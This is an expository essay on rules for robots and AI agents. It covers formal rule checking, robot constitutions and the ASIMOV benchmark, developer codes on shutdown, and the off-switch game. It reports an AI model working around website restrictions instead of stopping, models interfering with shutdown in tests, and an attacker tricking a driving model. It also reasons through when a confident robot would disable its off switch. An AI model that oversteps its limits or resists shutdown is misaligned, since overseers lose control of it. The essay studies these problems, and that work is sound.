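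That removes the contradiction but reduces the user's autonomy, because after a minute the fall rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes. It can also delay a fire call by up to a minute. A better repair is to let the smoke alarm cancel the ban, and Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules. Even when the checker proves that two rules clash, people have to decide which one should yield.

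A second program, which checks all the rules together, found a worse problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the fall rule would stop the robot from calling help for the people who need it most. No two rules contradict each other, so the program can find this fault only because designers also enter what the robot must remain able to do. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. If it mistakes a groan for an answer, it will treat an injured person as having refused help.

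Engineers can also check a design against the rules. In one proposed design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the call went out five minutes after a fall, one minute later than the rules allowed.

The rules may still be incomplete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they list as an open problem the lack of a criterion for when to stop adding exceptions. Timing is another open problem, because a person's consent to being filmed may last for weeks, while a robot updates its view of the world many times a second. Designers therefore have to specify how often the robot should ask again.

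### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 a roboticist said that nobody could build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that designers place at the start of a model's instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a way to write such constitutions automatically and a set of tests called the ASIMOV benchmark. The team produced the rules and the main set of test questions in one process.

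1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices from cameras worn by people or mounted on robots.
2. A vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text, proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator then made the change.
3. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture. For each context, it wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, and rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
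4. People voted on which instructions in the test set were undesirable.

The contexts matter because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler. A smaller, hand-collected set of photographs pairs instructions such as "place finger under this" with scenes where only the picture shows whether the instruction is dangerous. Another set comes from 338,265 injuries that American hospitals recorded in 2023. The model rewrote each injury report as a situation with safer and riskier choices, and made questions harder by adding a detail that should reverse the answer. The rest of the benchmark consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

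The model assembled a constitution by going through thousands of generated rules and adding only those that the list didn't already cover and that caused no ethical conflict. It then repeatedly invented a situation in which a rule gave a bad result and rewrote the rule to handle it. For example, a robot surgeon that strictly obeyed Asimov's ban on injuring humans would refuse to operate, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

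Sermanet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare 339 constitutions, scoring each by the percentage of instructions on which the model's judgement agreed with people's. They ran each test in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Rules | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
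|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 3 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 3 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Rules about a "good person", amended once | 2 | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Generated from science fiction, amended twice | 32 | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Generated from pictures, amended ten times | 128 | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

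The main result, 84.3% in the last row, is almost 26 points above the score without a constitution. Most of that gain comes from the adversary mode, where the model's values are reversed and a model without a constitution has no other rules to follow. In normal mode the gain is only about 4 points, and two short rules about a good person scored slightly higher than the 128 long ones. Because 339 constitutions were compared, the best one's lead is probably due in part to chance. Amending a constitution did not always help, and it lowered the score of Asimov's laws in both modes.

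The adversary results support long, specific rules for a model that somebody has tampered with. Whether a robot may leave a fenced area doesn't depend on the model's concept of good, so reversing that concept changes little. But Sermanet and colleagues recommend constitutions partly because people can read and correct them, and few factory managers would properly review the longer version, which has 297,982 characters, or roughly 50,000 words. The 32-rule version looks like the better choice because it scores only two points lower and is 24 times shorter.

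An agreement score also gives every mistake the same weight. In a live demonstration, the system correctly refused to let a knife be used on a hand, but it also refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. A robot whose only mistakes were inconvenient refusals like the second one could have the same score as a robot whose only mistakes were allowing actions that cause serious injuries.

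Sermanet and colleagues also suggest using a second model, with its own constitution, to check the main model's commands before the robot carries them out. This resembles run-time assurance, except that the monitor is as complex as the system it checks. They tested it on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model, for example into ignoring a red light. The second model caught all seven errors with several of the constitutions, and also with no constitution when it was instructed to reason step by step and treat the scene as real. The result supports having a second check more than it supports using constitutions, and with only seven cases, the true success rate could be as low as about 65%. As with SafeAgentBench, the models tested are out of date, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing constitutions.

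### Developers' rules on stopping

Companies that build general AI agents also write rules for their models' behavior in ordinary language. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a 37-page draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) notes that it is meant to guide the development of models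 from 2027.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because then OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. Instead, the models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. It treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, and relies on the model's judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

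Microsoft's rule is easier to test because an observer can usually tell whether a model accepted a shutdown. It is harder to tell whether a model has worked around a rule. If an agent has to download a report from a website that blocks automated downloads, using another person's password would clearly be a workaround. Finding the same report in the publisher's public archive might be ordinary resourcefulness, or it might defeat the purpose of the block. OpenAI's approach can handle such cases if the model's judgement is good, but a regulator would struggle to predict what the model will do.

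Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from the same month, shows why Microsoft would want such a rule. It reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Microsoft's draft prohibits this behaviour, but it applies to other models, so the incidents don't show whether the rule works.

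A reward for finishing tasks could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. If a finished task scores 10 and an abandoned one scores 0, a workaround with a 90% chance of success has an expected score of 9, while stopping scores 0. An instruction to stop has to overcome that difference, through training or through the model's tendency to follow instructions. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a step that depends on neither and is equivalent to Waymo taking its cars off the freeway.

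### Protecting itself and accepting shutdown

Designers usually instruct a vehicle to preserve itself, as Asimov's third law instructed robots, but Microsoft's draft tells AI models not to resist being switched off. The two instructions concern different threats. A spacecraft protects itself against hazards that nobody chose, such as cold, collisions and flat batteries, while shutdown is a decision by a person who has authority over the system and may have information it lacks.

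Turning a system "off" also has different consequences for different systems. The Orca drone's "disarm" setting cut power to its motors while it was 60 metres up, so a flying vehicle should respond to a stop command by landing. A software agent can usually stop where it is, but one that is halfway through moving a company's files may first have to finish or undo the current step. A rule about accepting shutdown should specify which of these responses it requires, or an agent could use "finishing safely" as a reason to continue.

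The larger difficulty is that an agent may resist shutdown even if nobody has told it to survive. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight can't do so while it is off, so plans that keep it running score higher. The same is true of almost any goal. A vehicle's designers can find the rule that protects the vehicle and rank it below the safety of people, but an agent's reason to keep running follows from its task, so there is no such rule to edit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, but deleting every mention of self-protection from a document like this would not remove the agent's incentive to keep running.

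### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch enabled. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value it doesn't know. It can disable the switch and act immediately, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the human knows which.

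- Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot gains 6 by deferring. In general, if U is the value of the action and E means the average over the robot's beliefs, the gain is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is never negative when the human is always right. The robot keeps its switch because the human's decision carries information about U. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring and acting are both worth 10, the gain is zero, and the slightest chance of human error makes disabling the switch the better choice.

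Humans do make errors. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below about 46%. An uncertain robot should therefore defer even to a fairly unreliable person. A confident one is much less tolerant, as the next table shows for a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

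| Robot's belief that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice, by the robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 6.35 | Defer |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.98 | Defer |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.40 | Act |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that a robot that is too certain of what people want, and knows that they can be irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain will ask about everything and be too slow to be useful. Waymo's cars were similarly slow when they all asked for confirmation at once.

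If the 99% is justified, the robot in the last row is right to act, since deferring would lose about 0.3 on average. But the robot may be overconfident. If the true probability is still 70%, acting is worth only 1 and deferring is worth 6.35, so the robot loses 5.35 on average by acting, and it cannot detect the error from its own calculation.

One reply is to keep the robot uncertain by having it treat its stated goal as evidence of what its designers wanted, as in inverse reward design. This helps early on, but a robot that learns from people becomes more certain, so its reason to defer weakens with experience, and also if what it has learned is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers another reply. It models the human as sending the robot a message about their preferences, and shows that the human has no incentive to lie. That removes one reason for a robot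 to distrust people, but an honest person can still be mistaken.

A flat rule to accept shutdown, like Microsoft's, doesn't depend on the robot's estimate. With these numbers, the rule loses about 0.3 when a robot's 99% confidence is justified and saves 5.35 when the true probability is 70%, so it is worth having if more than about 5% of 99%-confident robots are overconfident in this way. Developers can't yet measure confidence well enough to rule that out, so the flat rule is safer, even though it will sometimes stop a system that was right.

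A rule telling a system to allow shutdown helps only if the system follows it. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, and the wording of their instructions affected how often they did so. Developers can rely less on the wording by putting the off switch on a separate computer that the agent has no permission to change. The agent could still try to persuade a person not to use the switch.
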